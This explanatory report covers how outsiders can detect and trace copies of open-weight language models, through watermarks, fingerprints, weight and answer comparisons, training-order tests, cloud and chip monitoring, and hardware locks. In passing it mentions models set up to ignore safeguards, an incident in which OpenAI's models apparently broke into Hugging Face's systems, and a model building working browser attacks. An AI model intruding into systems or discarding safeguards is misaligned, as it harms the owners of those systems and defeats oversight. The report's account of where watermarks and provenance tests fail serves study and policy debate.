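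Researchers can look for copies of language models that someone has set up to ignore safeguards. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with a standard "uncensored" instruction, roughly one in 870. It calls this a lower bound because the scan could read only some hosts' instructions, and derivatives already trained to drop the safeguards don't need one. But the 201 owners weren't necessarily doing harm. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into its systems, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial American models refused because the records contained working attack code. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company then ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own machines. A count of models that will handle attack code would therefore include models used by investigators as well as attackers.

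### Traces left in incidents

Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 is also an example of private use becoming known, in this case because the company's chief executive talked about it. Z.ai had no way to see that a copy of its model was being used to work on a break-in. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, outsiders could have found at most a download.

Investigators usually have to rely on the traces that people leave when they misuse a model. Suppose that malicious software sends questions to a language model on the attacker's own server. An analyst who captures the software may find the server's address, the model's name and perhaps the instructions that the attacker wrote for it. This would be unusually good evidence of one copy's lineage, deployment and use. But if the attacker had instead used the model only to write the software, the analyst would have just the finished code, which rarely shows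 whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

Even a server's address may not show who is behind an attack. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can send their requests to other people's exposed hosts for free, while the owners pay for the electricity. If the model on such a host can also call other software, the attack may appear to come from an ordinary household, and an investigator who traces it correctly would find another victim instead of the attacker.

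When people use a model to make images, the images themselves circulate. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported a 26,385% increase in AI-generated abuse videos between 2024 and 2025, a figure that Mai and colleagues quote. That is about 265 times as many, so the count must have started from a low base. The count depends partly on where analysts looked, but that can't explain an increase this large. The authorities can therefore tell that use has grown enormously, but not which models people used, because those who share such images seldom say how they made them.

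Police can sometimes learn more when they investigate a single suspect. If officers seize a computer and find a watermarked image, they may be able to tell which model produced it. Mai and colleagues point out that this can help distinguish someone who created an image from someone who only downloaded it. But the evidence is about one person, and police get it after a search, in a case they already knew about for some other reason.

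### Populations and individuals

Outsiders can therefore answer a fair number of questions about large groups, especially about change over time. They can tell that developers outside China have come to build on Chinese models, because the hub's tags, its downloads and the router traffic all moved the same way, and errors in one source would not produce the same trend in the others. They can also tell that thousands of people leave their models open to strangers, and that tens of thousands of add-ons for sexual deepfakes are available. They can't tell how many people hold a copy of a given model or what share of its use is harmful, because both would require knowing the total amount of use.

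Better statistics about groups also don't help much with rare and serious misuse. Qwen had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026 alone. If ten of those went to people planning a crime, the monthly figure would look the same without them, and so would every trend researchers derive from it.

Each method depends on a message that another computer receives, and a person who runs a model at home and keeps the results doesn't need to send one. All of the methods can miss the friend in the earlier example, who got a model on a memory stick and so appears in no hub's records. If the friend runs the model in Ollama with its default settings, an internet scan gets no reply from the laptop. The friend sends no requests through a router and publishes no derivative, and the model works just as well offline.

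## Can a copy be recognised by its weights or its outputs?

Private copies sometimes come to light. Somebody leaks a file, someone uploads a model to a hub without saying which model it was built from, or a start-up's chatbot behaves much like an open-weight model that the start-up never mentions. An examiner can then try to identify the model or its ancestor. Developers want to know this to enforce their licences. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives another reason: if an audit finds a fault in an open model, a company has to work out which of its own models inherited it.

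The examiner's options depend on what the developer prepared before release. They also depend on whether the examiner has the suspect model's file, can only send the model questions, or has only some text.

| Method | What the developer must have prepared | What the examiner needs | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in outputs | A secret key | A text or image, and the key | A model with this mark produced it |
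| Planted fingerprint | A secret question and answer, taught before release | Answers from the suspect | The suspect descends from the marked model |
| Comparison of weights | Nothing | Both files | The two models share an origin |
| Comparison of answers | Nothing | Answers from the suspect, the supposed parent and unrelated models | The suspect is unusually similar to the parent |
| Training-order test | A record of the order of the training data | The suspect's answers, or enough of its text | The suspect or its text depends on that training run |

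### Watermarks

To write each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate program picks one. The usual kind of watermark changes how that program picks. Suppose a secret key and the previous token together select a random quarter of the vocabulary, and the program slightly favours tokens from that quarter. Readers won't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 50 should be favoured ones. If 80 are, chance is a poor explanation, because fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary texts would have a count that high.

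Watermarking text by changing how tokens are picked works for a hosted model because the provider runs the program that picks them. With an open-weight model, the user runs that program, so the developer can't control how it picks tokens. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) concludes that developers of such models have to put the watermark into the weights.

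Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025) propose a fairly simple way of doing this in *GaussMark*. The developer chooses some of the weights in one layer of the model and adds a small random number to each before publishing the model. The list of these numbers is the secret key. The changes are so small that the model writes about as well as before.

To test a text, the developer calculates how a slight increase in each of the chosen weights would affect the probability of the model writing that text. This list of sensitivities is called the gradient. If the marked model wrote the text, the gradient should lean in the same direction as the key, because the key nudged the model towards what it wrote. If a person or an unrelated model wrote it, the two lists have nothing to do with each other. The test expresses this as one number:

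score = (key · gradient) ÷ (σ × length of the gradient)

The dot means multiplying each number in the key by its counterpart in the gradient and adding the results, and σ is the typical size of the key's numbers. For any text that doesn't depend on the key, the score follows the standard bell curve, whether a person or another model wrote it. The developer can therefore set the false positive rate by choosing a threshold. A threshold of 2.33 gives a rate of 1%, and 3.09 gives 0.1%.

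There is no such guarantee that marked text will be caught. Long texts are easier to recognise than short ones. Predictable texts are hard to recognise because there is little room for a signal when a model has only one sensible way to continue a sentence. Block and colleagues found that their mark was somewhat harder to detect than an older watermark that favours certain tokens, but it damaged the writing less.

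Gloaguen and colleagues add a requirement for open models that hosted models don't have, which they call durability. A durable mark remains detectable after the ordinary changes people make to open models. These changes can weaken or erase a mark even if the person making them has never heard of it. When they tested existing methods, including GaussMark, most survived some common changes but none was durable. Researchers have since begun to design marks that survive particular changes. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first text watermark designed to survive merging, and tests it on models merged several times. For image generators, Mai and colleagues describe the research on whether watermarks survive fine-tuning as mixed.

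Even a perfectly durable watermark would normally identify the model rather than the copy. Developers generally publish a single version, so text from every downloaded copy carries the same mark. A developer that approves each recipient could in principle give each one a differently marked file. It could then tell whose copy produced a leaked text, but not who had used that copy.

### Planted fingerprints

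A developer can also train a secret response into a model before release, such as a particular string of random digits in answer to a meaningless question. An examiner can later put the question to a suspect chatbot without access to its weights. If the expected answer is 40 random binary digits, an unrelated model would produce it by chance about once in a trillion attempts, so a single correct answer is strong evidence that the chatbot descends from the developer's model.

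In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) object to such methods mainly because the developer has to alter its own model, and has to do so before releasing it. Nobody can add a fingerprint to copies that people have already downloaded. The method also requires someone to query the suspected model, so it can't help identify which model wrote a text found on a website. And because a fingerprint works best when it is secret, it may be awkward to use as evidence in a public dispute.

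### Comparing two sets of weights

A developer that planted no identifying mark in its model can still compare the model's weights with those of the suspected copy. The distance between the two sets of weights isn't enough to show copying, because the examiner also has to know how far apart unrelated models usually are. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a statistical test.

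Such a test tries to rule out the null hypothesis that the models are independent, meaning that each was trained from its own random starting weights. It produces a p-value, the probability of a resemblance at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.01 means that one unrelated pair in a hundred would look at least this similar by chance. It doesn't mean that there is a 1% chance that these two models are unrelated, and confusing these probabilities can lead to serious mistakes when someone tests many models.

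The layers of a language model contain thousands of small units, whose order is arbitrary because training starts from random values. If one model has a unit that reacts to dates in position 500, an unrelated model may have a similar unit in position 7,000. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't reorder them. In the simplest version of the test, the examiner makes 99 versions of the first model with the units in random orders, then measures how close the original and each reordered version are to the suspected copy. If the two models are unrelated, the original is no more likely than any other version to come closest, so it will do so in about one test in a hundred. A test in which the original comes closest therefore has a p-value of 0.01. If the suspect was derived from the first model, the original should come closest every time.

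A more powerful version pairs each unit in one model with its best match in the other, then checks whether matched units are in the same positions. Combining results from all layers can produce extremely small p-values.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. Public documentation showed that 69 of these were related, and the test identified all 69. It still clearly identified the origin of one derivative, a mathematics model called Llemma, after further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as much as its parent's original training. To check for false positives, they also trained two models in the same way on the same data, but with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. The test did not flag them as related.

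The exact p-values depend on assumptions about how the developer trained its model, and both models must have the same design. For other cases, including models that someone may have disguised, Zhu and colleagues built a second test. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 on the 141 unrelated pairs, as proper p-values would be. On all the related pairs, they were practically zero. The test can also compare individual layers, and Zhu and colleagues used it to work out which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were the starting point for each layer of two smaller models that Meta made from it.

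A match shows only that two models have a common origin. Two models that different companies fine-tuned from Llama 2 will match, although neither company copied the other. The method also deliberately ignores distillation, so it counts a distilled model that started from its own random weights as independent of its teacher. Comparing weights therefore could not prove the kind of copying that Anthropic accused Alibaba's affiliates of, even if Anthropic had both models' weights.

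### Comparing answers

Many suspected copies are available only through a chat window or an API, so the examiner can't get their weights. Raw similarity between answers is a poor substitute. Zhu and colleagues found that two independent models made predictions closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama did, although Code Llama is a derivative of Llama 2 for programmers. To interpret a similarity score, the examiner needs some idea of how similar unrelated models are.

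Nikolić and colleagues test whether a suspect model derives from a supposed parent by using control models, which are known not to be the suspect's parent. They send the same random prompts to all the models, avoiding beginnings such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way. They then count how often the suspect's next token matches that of the supposed parent and of each control. Suppose that the suspect agrees with the supposed parent on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the most similar control on 40%. This ten-point difference is nearly eight times the typical random error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A one-point difference would be smaller than that error. The test reports a match only if the suspect agrees with the supposed parent more often than with every control, by a convincing margin.

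The method was tested on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, it found 80–90% of the true matches, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. Nearly all the reported matches were correct when it checked one suspected parent named in advance instead of searching through many candidates.

Using more prompts did not always help. The test found more of the true derivatives but also produced more false matches, because it began to pick up faint similarities between unrelated models. Two medical chatbots may resemble each other because they learned from similar textbooks. The choice of controls matters for the same reason. An examiner who uses general-purpose models as controls for a medical chatbot may mistake ordinary medical knowledge for evidence of copying. In the more varied of two collections of models, fewer than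 10% of matches were correct when the researchers used only four randomly chosen controls.

A newer method, *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), checks whether two models make the same mistakes. It is named after the family trees that scholars draw for old manuscripts, based on the variants that copyists passed on. The program gives the original model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the options in several orders. It keeps 40 questions that the model answers wrongly, confidently and consistently, preferring wrong answers that an unrelated model rarely gives. It then gives those 40 to the suspected copy and counts how many of the same wrong answers the copy chooses. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and its chat version gave the same answer to 39 of the 40. Qwen3 1.7B, a separately trained model from the same company, matched on 10, the number expected from guessing among four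 options.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma and the method of Nikolić and colleagues on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs, while the other method found only 19.4%. The difference is mostly due to prompt format. Half of the original models received plain text, while many of the suspects received the same questions in chat format, as a real chatbot would, which changed their next tokens. When every model received plain text, the best of the older methods found 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%. Zhang and colleagues had an interest in beating the older methods, but the mismatch they tested is realistic, since an examiner often doesn't know what instructions a company has put in front of a user's question.

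In another test, they varied the suspects' instructions and settings, or let them look things up. Stemma found 93.5% of the related pairs at the same rate of false positives. They also counted distilled models as related, which the comparison of weights does not. However, neither they nor Nikolić and colleagues tested suspects whose owners tried to avoid recognition. The largest models in their experiments had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to a model as large as Kimi K3.

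### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues found that a model's derivatives inherit a faint trace of the order of the original's training data. Models memorise texts used late in training slightly better than those used early. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so this order is random and specific to each training run. An unrelated model cannot acquire the same trace, even if it was trained on exactly the same texts.

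To look for this memory, the developer measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample of its training data. Some sentences are easier to predict than others, so the developer can adjust for this with a model known to be unrelated. It then checks whether texts from later in training tend to have higher probabilities. Under the null hypothesis, the suspect is independent of the developer's training run, and any correlation with the training order is due to chance. Even for the original model, the correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, but with enough text it can be clearly distinguished from chance.

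Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models with public training data. In all but six cases the p-value was at most one in 100 million. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had made noticeably worse than their parent at predicting text. They also found what looks like an error in the documentation of a popular Pythia model, which was apparently trained on a different version of the dataset than its makers stated.

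The same idea can work with text alone, without access to the suspected model. One approach counts how many short passages the text shares with each part of the training data, and checks whether it shares more with the later parts. This needs at least several hundred thousand tokens, far more than a few social media posts contain. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could still use it to estimate what share of all the text on a platform comes from its model. That would be a rare measurement of actual use, though it would cover only the text that people publish.

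The other approach is to repeat the last part of the training several times with the data in new orders, then test whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained ones do. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the typical p-value was about 0.001, but the results varied widely. In experiments with very small models, this approach stopped working once the original was fine-tuned on 1% as much data as its initial training used.

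The test requires the training data in their original order, which few developers publish, so usually only the developer could run it and others would have to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of some harmless portion of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that an outsider could check.

### From pairs to family trees

A hub's family trees of models depend on what uploaders declare. If the tests can tell whether two models are related, researchers could in principle use them to add links that uploaders leave out. Casper and colleagues report that Horwitz and colleagues have reconstructed a family tree from weights alone.

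Doing this for a whole hub is much harder. Casper and colleagues estimate that charting Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, or about one per model. That would be enough to look for the descendants of a single parent, but comparing every pair among 3 million models would take about 4.5 trillion comparisons. People may also upload thousands of new models every day.

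A merged model has two or more parents, so it doesn't fit into a simple tree. Existing methods mostly assume one parent, and Casper and colleagues say that measuring how much each parent contributed will need finer methods. This matters for licences because a test that only shows whether two models are related would give the same result for a company that contributed 5% of a merged model as for one that contributed 95%.

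### When most matches are wrong

When descendants of a model are rare, most of the matches in a search for them can be false, as with a classifier that looks for rare attacks. Suppose a hub holds 2,000,000 models and a developer wants to find all the descendants of its own model. Its test detects 95% of descendants and wrongly flags 0.1% of other models. How much the developer can trust a match depends on how many descendants the hub holds.

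| | If 20,000 are descendants | If 200 are descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Descendants found | 19,000 | 190 |
| Other models wrongly flagged | 1,980 | about 2,000 |
| Share of matches that are right | about 91% | about 9% |

The test is the same in both columns, but a developer who sent a legal threat after every match would be right ten times out of eleven in the first case and only one time out of eleven in the second. The developer also wouldn't know which case it was in, because it is still trying to find out how many descendants there are.

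No published test of answers alone has demonstrated such a low error rate. Stemma's 87.8% came with 1% false positives. At that rate, a search of this hub would produce about 20,000 wrong matches. If there were 200 true descendants, fewer than one match in a hundred would be right. Zhang and colleagues had 672 unrelated pairs, too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, since that would be less than one pair. They warn against using Stemma as the only basis for an accusation.

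Nikolić and colleagues report that 90–95% of matches were correct, but this share depends on the mix of models as well as on the test. In their larger collection, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives. On a hub where one model in ten thousand descends from a given parent, the share of correct matches would be much lower.

Tests with exact p-values produce far fewer false matches. If a developer accepted only p-values below one in 100 million, it should expect about 0.02 false matches among 2,000,000 unrelated models, so probably none. But these tests can require a lot of computation. The training-order test used about 100,000 tokens for each Pythia derivative. At that rate, testing the whole hub would take 200 billion tokens, and more if some models needed a larger sample. A sensible developer would probably start with a test that needs less computation, then download the flagged models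 from the hub and compare their weights.

Base rates matter much less when the examiner already has reason to suspect a specific model. Suppose a former employee says a company's "own" model is a fine-tuned copy, and the examiner thinks there is a 50% chance that this is true. A positive result from the test with 95% detection and 0.1% false positives would then raise the probability to about 99.9%. These methods are therefore much better for confirming a suspicion about one model than for finding copies among millions.

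### A suspect has to turn up first

Developers don't seem to use these methods much. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods in the reports on ten widely downloaded model families, or in those on several image and video generators that people often use for deepfakes. Developers may still use such methods without reporting them, and a company with a secret fingerprint would have some reason to keep quiet about it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the use of tools for marking and tracing AI content as inconsistent. If most developers did publish their models without marks, examiners can only compare weights, answers and training records.

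A model's weights can be very good evidence of lineage. Zhu and colleagues compared Miqu-70B, a model from Mistral, with Meta's Llama 2 70B and got a p-value too small for their computer to store as an ordinary number, which leaves no reasonable doubt that the two share an origin. But they could make the comparison only because somebody had leaked Miqu's weights. Unless a developer has locked its model to particular hardware, an examiner cannot test a copy that someone keeps on a private machine. Even with Miqu's weights, Zhu and colleagues could not tell how many people had run the model or what they had used it for.

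## Can the machines that run copies be watched instead?

People can copy a model's file without limit, but running it takes enough memory to hold the weights and fast chips to calculate with them. Large machines are expensive, and relatively few companies make them or rent them out, so a government that can't find the copies might watch the machines. Developers could instead supply monitoring software with the model, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the weights can easily switch it off.

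The formula for a model's file size shows where monitoring the machines could work. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory. Running a model takes somewhat more memory than its weights occupy, because the machine must also store the conversation.

| Model | Weights at about 4 bits each | Machine that runs it at a useful speed | Outsider who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | Ordinary laptop | Nobody |
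| 32 billion parameters | 16 GB | Home computer with one top gaming card | Nobody |
| 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | Server with eight H100s | The company that rents it out |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 1.56 TB | Several such servers | The company that rents them out |

An organisation rich enough to buy its own servers has no such company watching it, although whoever sold it the chips should know about the sale.

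A model can sometimes run on a computer without enough memory to hold it, though slowly. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an experimental program that ran a model of 1.5 TB with only 25 GB of memory. One way to do this is to keep most of the weights on a disk and read them when needed. Kimi K3 uses about 50 billion parameters for each token, which take up 28 GB at 4.5 bits each. A disk that reads 7 GB a second would need four seconds per token, so an answer of 500 tokens could take over half an hour. That is too slow for a chatbot, but someone with one important question could leave the computer running overnight. Watching data centres is therefore better suited to detecting misuse that needs many answers quickly, such as running hundreds of AI agents at once.

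### What a cloud company can see

Hosting companies that run open-weight models and sell the answers receive every request. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. So much of the use of open-weight models passes through companies that could inspect it. But a customer who dislikes inspection can take the same model to another host. Customers banned by Anthropic can't do this with Claude, because no other company has its own copy.

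Other cloud companies rent out machines and leave the software to the customer. They know the account, the payment method, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and roughly how much data goes in and out. They can learn little about the model from this. A server with eight H100s might be running a chatbot with a trillion parameters, training a much smaller model or simulating the weather.

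The company could learn more by searching its customers' disks. A scanner could recognise an exact copy of a published model by its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. It would miss most derivatives, because changing the weights changes the checksum. The company would also have to search the files of hospitals, law firms and everyone else who rents a server. A match would show only that the customer had a model that anyone may download.

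Know-your-customer checks are less intrusive. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal never took effect. Banks have made similar checks for decades, so the method is mature. But the checks cost money and make it harder for people with good reasons for anonymity, such as dissidents, to rent a machine. An investigator who traced an attack to a rented server would have a name to start from, though it might belong to a victim of identity theft, as the stolen API keys show.

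Such checks can't easily pick out a dangerous customer in advance, because serious misuse may need very little computing. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, eight of them cost $240 for ten hours. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A bill of that size would look ordinary to a cloud company.

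### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States does now require some data centres to find out who their customers are, but for a different purpose. In 2009, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, concluded that renting out computing power was not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that was not allowed to import advanced American chips could therefore rent the same chips in another country. The bureau wants to stop companies from getting around its restrictions in this way, according to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

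The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows that they will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Sellers and data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. A data centre that starts serving such companies after receiving its chips also needs a licence. One that already served them when the rule took effect has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue.

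Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", at one data centre or across several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts as 15,832 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Kimi K3's weights fill the memory of about twenty H100s, so a data centre could supply Chinese companies with enough chips for more than thirty copies without reaching the threshold.

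The rule thus targets companies that train or run AI on a large scale. A data centre that complies learns who owns its customers and how much computing they use, but needn't find out which models they run. It has to ask what the computing is for only if a customer wants the exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. The rule also removed the export classification for model weights from an earlier regulation, which the government never enforced.

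For some chips, the US government already asks for more detail. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 requires applicants for certain export licences to list remote users who are based in any of eight places, including China and Russia, or who belong to companies from those places. The buyer must also screen customers and keep out unauthorised ones. The government gets a list of users, but again doesn't learn which models they use.

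The November rule has only a modest effect on privacy, because it concerns who owns companies and nobody has to read their requests. It could be expensive for data centres that serve customers from many countries. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing they supply to the companies the rule covers. The rule is in force but may still change, since the bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

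The rule is mainly about data centres abroad, but most of the world's large machines are in the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the US and about 10% to China. An American who rents a server in Texas to misuse a copied model has no connection to an embargoed country, so the rule doesn't require anyone to check.

### Where the chips are

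Customer checks cover only machines whose owners obey the law. In the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, which would be 120,000 H100s at $25,000 each. The American bureau has very few staff to follow supply chains across many countries, so some lawmakers want chips to have built-in location verification, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

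The most developed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer returns after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. If that server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. A slow answer is less informative, because the chip might be far away or the network might be busy. Using servers in several places narrows down the chip's location further.

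Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had developed technology that could meet some requirements of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory. However, NBC News reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the bill and calls such features "complex, costly, and unproven". The technique seems past the idea stage, but nobody has shown that it works reliably for hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may not want to cooperate.

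US lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original text, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, would require location checks on the chips it covers within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would have to report problems such as disabled tracking. By July 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a version, and the Senate's annual defence bill was due to include another, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article reproduced by Senator Banks's office.

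Opponents worry about surveillance and about foreign buyers losing trust in American chips. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out any requirement for a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The law would therefore not require a smuggled chip to stop working. The group also argues that the checks protect privacy. That is fairly convincing for a chip in a large data centre, whose rough location is hardly a secret. It would be less convincing if a government extended the checks to gaming cards, because a card's location is often somebody's home.

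Location checks on chips would help track copied models mainly by showing which data centres exist, so that someone could ask the owners about their customers. A check would give the same result whether the chip was running Kimi K3, a closed model or nothing at all.

### Weights that run only on approved machines

A more direct approach is to tie the model to the machine. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford and colleagues (2024) propose ways to make a model inconvenient to use on hardware other than the kind its developer chose. One is to adjust the weights so that the model works badly after quantisation, which would make it harder to fit on a smaller machine. Another is to make the model depend on particular characteristics of a chip, such as how long certain calculations take. They found that such locks slowed the model very little on approved hardware. The locks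 are meant to deter unauthorised use, but a determined and skilled person may still be able to adapt the model.

The developer doesn't necessarily learn anything from a lock of this kind. A laptop that refuses to run a stolen model sends no report, and neither does an approved server that runs it. To find out where a model is running, the developer could encrypt the weights and make each machine ask for the key. Some data-centre chips, including the H100, can keep data encrypted until it is inside a protected part of the machine, and can produce a signed statement about their own identity and settings. The steps would be as follows:

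1. The user downloads the encrypted weights, which are useless without the key.
2. The user's machine sends the developer a signed statement of which chip and software it has.
3. The developer checks the statement and, if it approves, sends the key to the protected part of the machine.
4. The machine decrypts the weights there and runs the model, without showing the weights to the user.

The developer would then have a list of machines that had started the model, and could refuse new keys if it discovered a serious fault. The list would give much better information about deployment than internet scans do. It wouldn't include users' requests unless the approved software also reported them. If it did, a hospital that had chosen a local model to keep its records private would lose that privacy.

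The hardware already exists, but it is expensive, and few people have it at home. Customers would also depend on the developer to keep the key service running. If the company went bankrupt or its government ordered it to stop, they could lose access, much as Fable 5's users did in June. Researchers would need permission to study or fine-tune the weights, so the model would be open only in a limited sense. The lock also has to be in place from the start, because it can't be added to copies of Qwen or Llama that people already have, and it no longer protects a model once somebody has obtained the unencrypted weights.

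Running a model while its weights stay encrypted wouldn't require special chips, but it takes enormous extra computation and so far works only for models less than a hundredth the size of one that runs on an ordinary laptop.

### When large models become small

All of these methods work best while a capable model needs a large machine. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest hosted models in December 2024, scored 75% that month on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In July 2025, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the South Korean company LG scored 74%. Stored at 4 bits each, its weights take up 16 GB. A smaller DeepSeek model, with about 8 billion parameters, scored 61% in May 2025, slightly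 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 60% seven months earlier.

The real lag is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so a small model that matches a large one on science questions may be worse at ordinary work. The estimate is also over a year old, and the largest open models have since become much bigger. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk for software engineers, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on a single gaming card with 32 GB of memory would match GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models, in roughly 18 months. Epoch AI finds that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so the total lag would be nearly two years.

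Either figure causes problems for a rule based on the size of machines. If the memory needed for a certain ability shrinks by the same factor every year, the time until it fits on a home computer is:

years = log(memory needed now ÷ memory at home) ÷ log(yearly shrinkage)

A model that requires 500 GB of memory needs about 16 times as much as a 32 GB gaming card has. If the memory needed for the same ability falls to a quarter every year, the card could run a model with that ability in two years. If it falls only to half every year, that takes four years. At the faster rate, a model ten times larger would add less than two years, so even a very large model's abilities wouldn't stay confined to data centres for long.

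Thresholds for computing power weaken in a similar way. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about six each year. After two years, a developer could stay below a fixed limit and still train a model that would once have needed about 36 times as much computation. For running models, *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and stronger competition, which don't reduce the amount of computation needed. If better models reduce that amount by a factor of three each year, work that now needs 760 H100s, enough to reach the threshold in the November rule, would need only about 85 two years later.

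A government could keep lowering its threshold to track a particular dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in widely used software. Before long, the threshold would cover university departments and small firms, and then gaming computers and laptops. Watching those would mean monitoring what millions of people do on their own machines, greatly reducing their privacy, to find a very small number of criminals. If the government kept the threshold where it was, it could still track the newest and largest models, but no longer the older ability.

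Monitoring large machines can therefore give others time to prepare. For somewhere between six months and a few years after an ability first appears, most people who want to use it on a large scale need a data centre, and its owner can at least find out who they are. If the ability is finding flaws in software, software companies could use it during that time to find and repair flaws in their own products, before anyone with a gaming computer has it too, although the repairs help only people who install them. A delay of a year or two is worth less for an ability against which there is no good defence, such as help with making a biological weapon, because the danger will be much the same when the delay ends.

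## Can copying be prevented or undone?

OpenAI could undo its harmful April 2025 update of GPT-4o, but it can't undo its release of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues use this contrast to show that open weights spread irreversibly. Some people go further and argue that policy must accept copying as a fact. According to the AI reporter Tony Peng, published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy (2026) quotes Peng and disagrees with him in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. They may each be right about different models, because some copies are much easier to suppress than others.

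### Withdrawing a published model

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a set of three language models, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people who had already downloaded it put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. A hosting company was also offering the largest version to its customers by then, as OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* recounts. None of this necessarily broke any rules, because the release page on Hugging Face gave two of the three models the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute them and can't be revoked by the owner.

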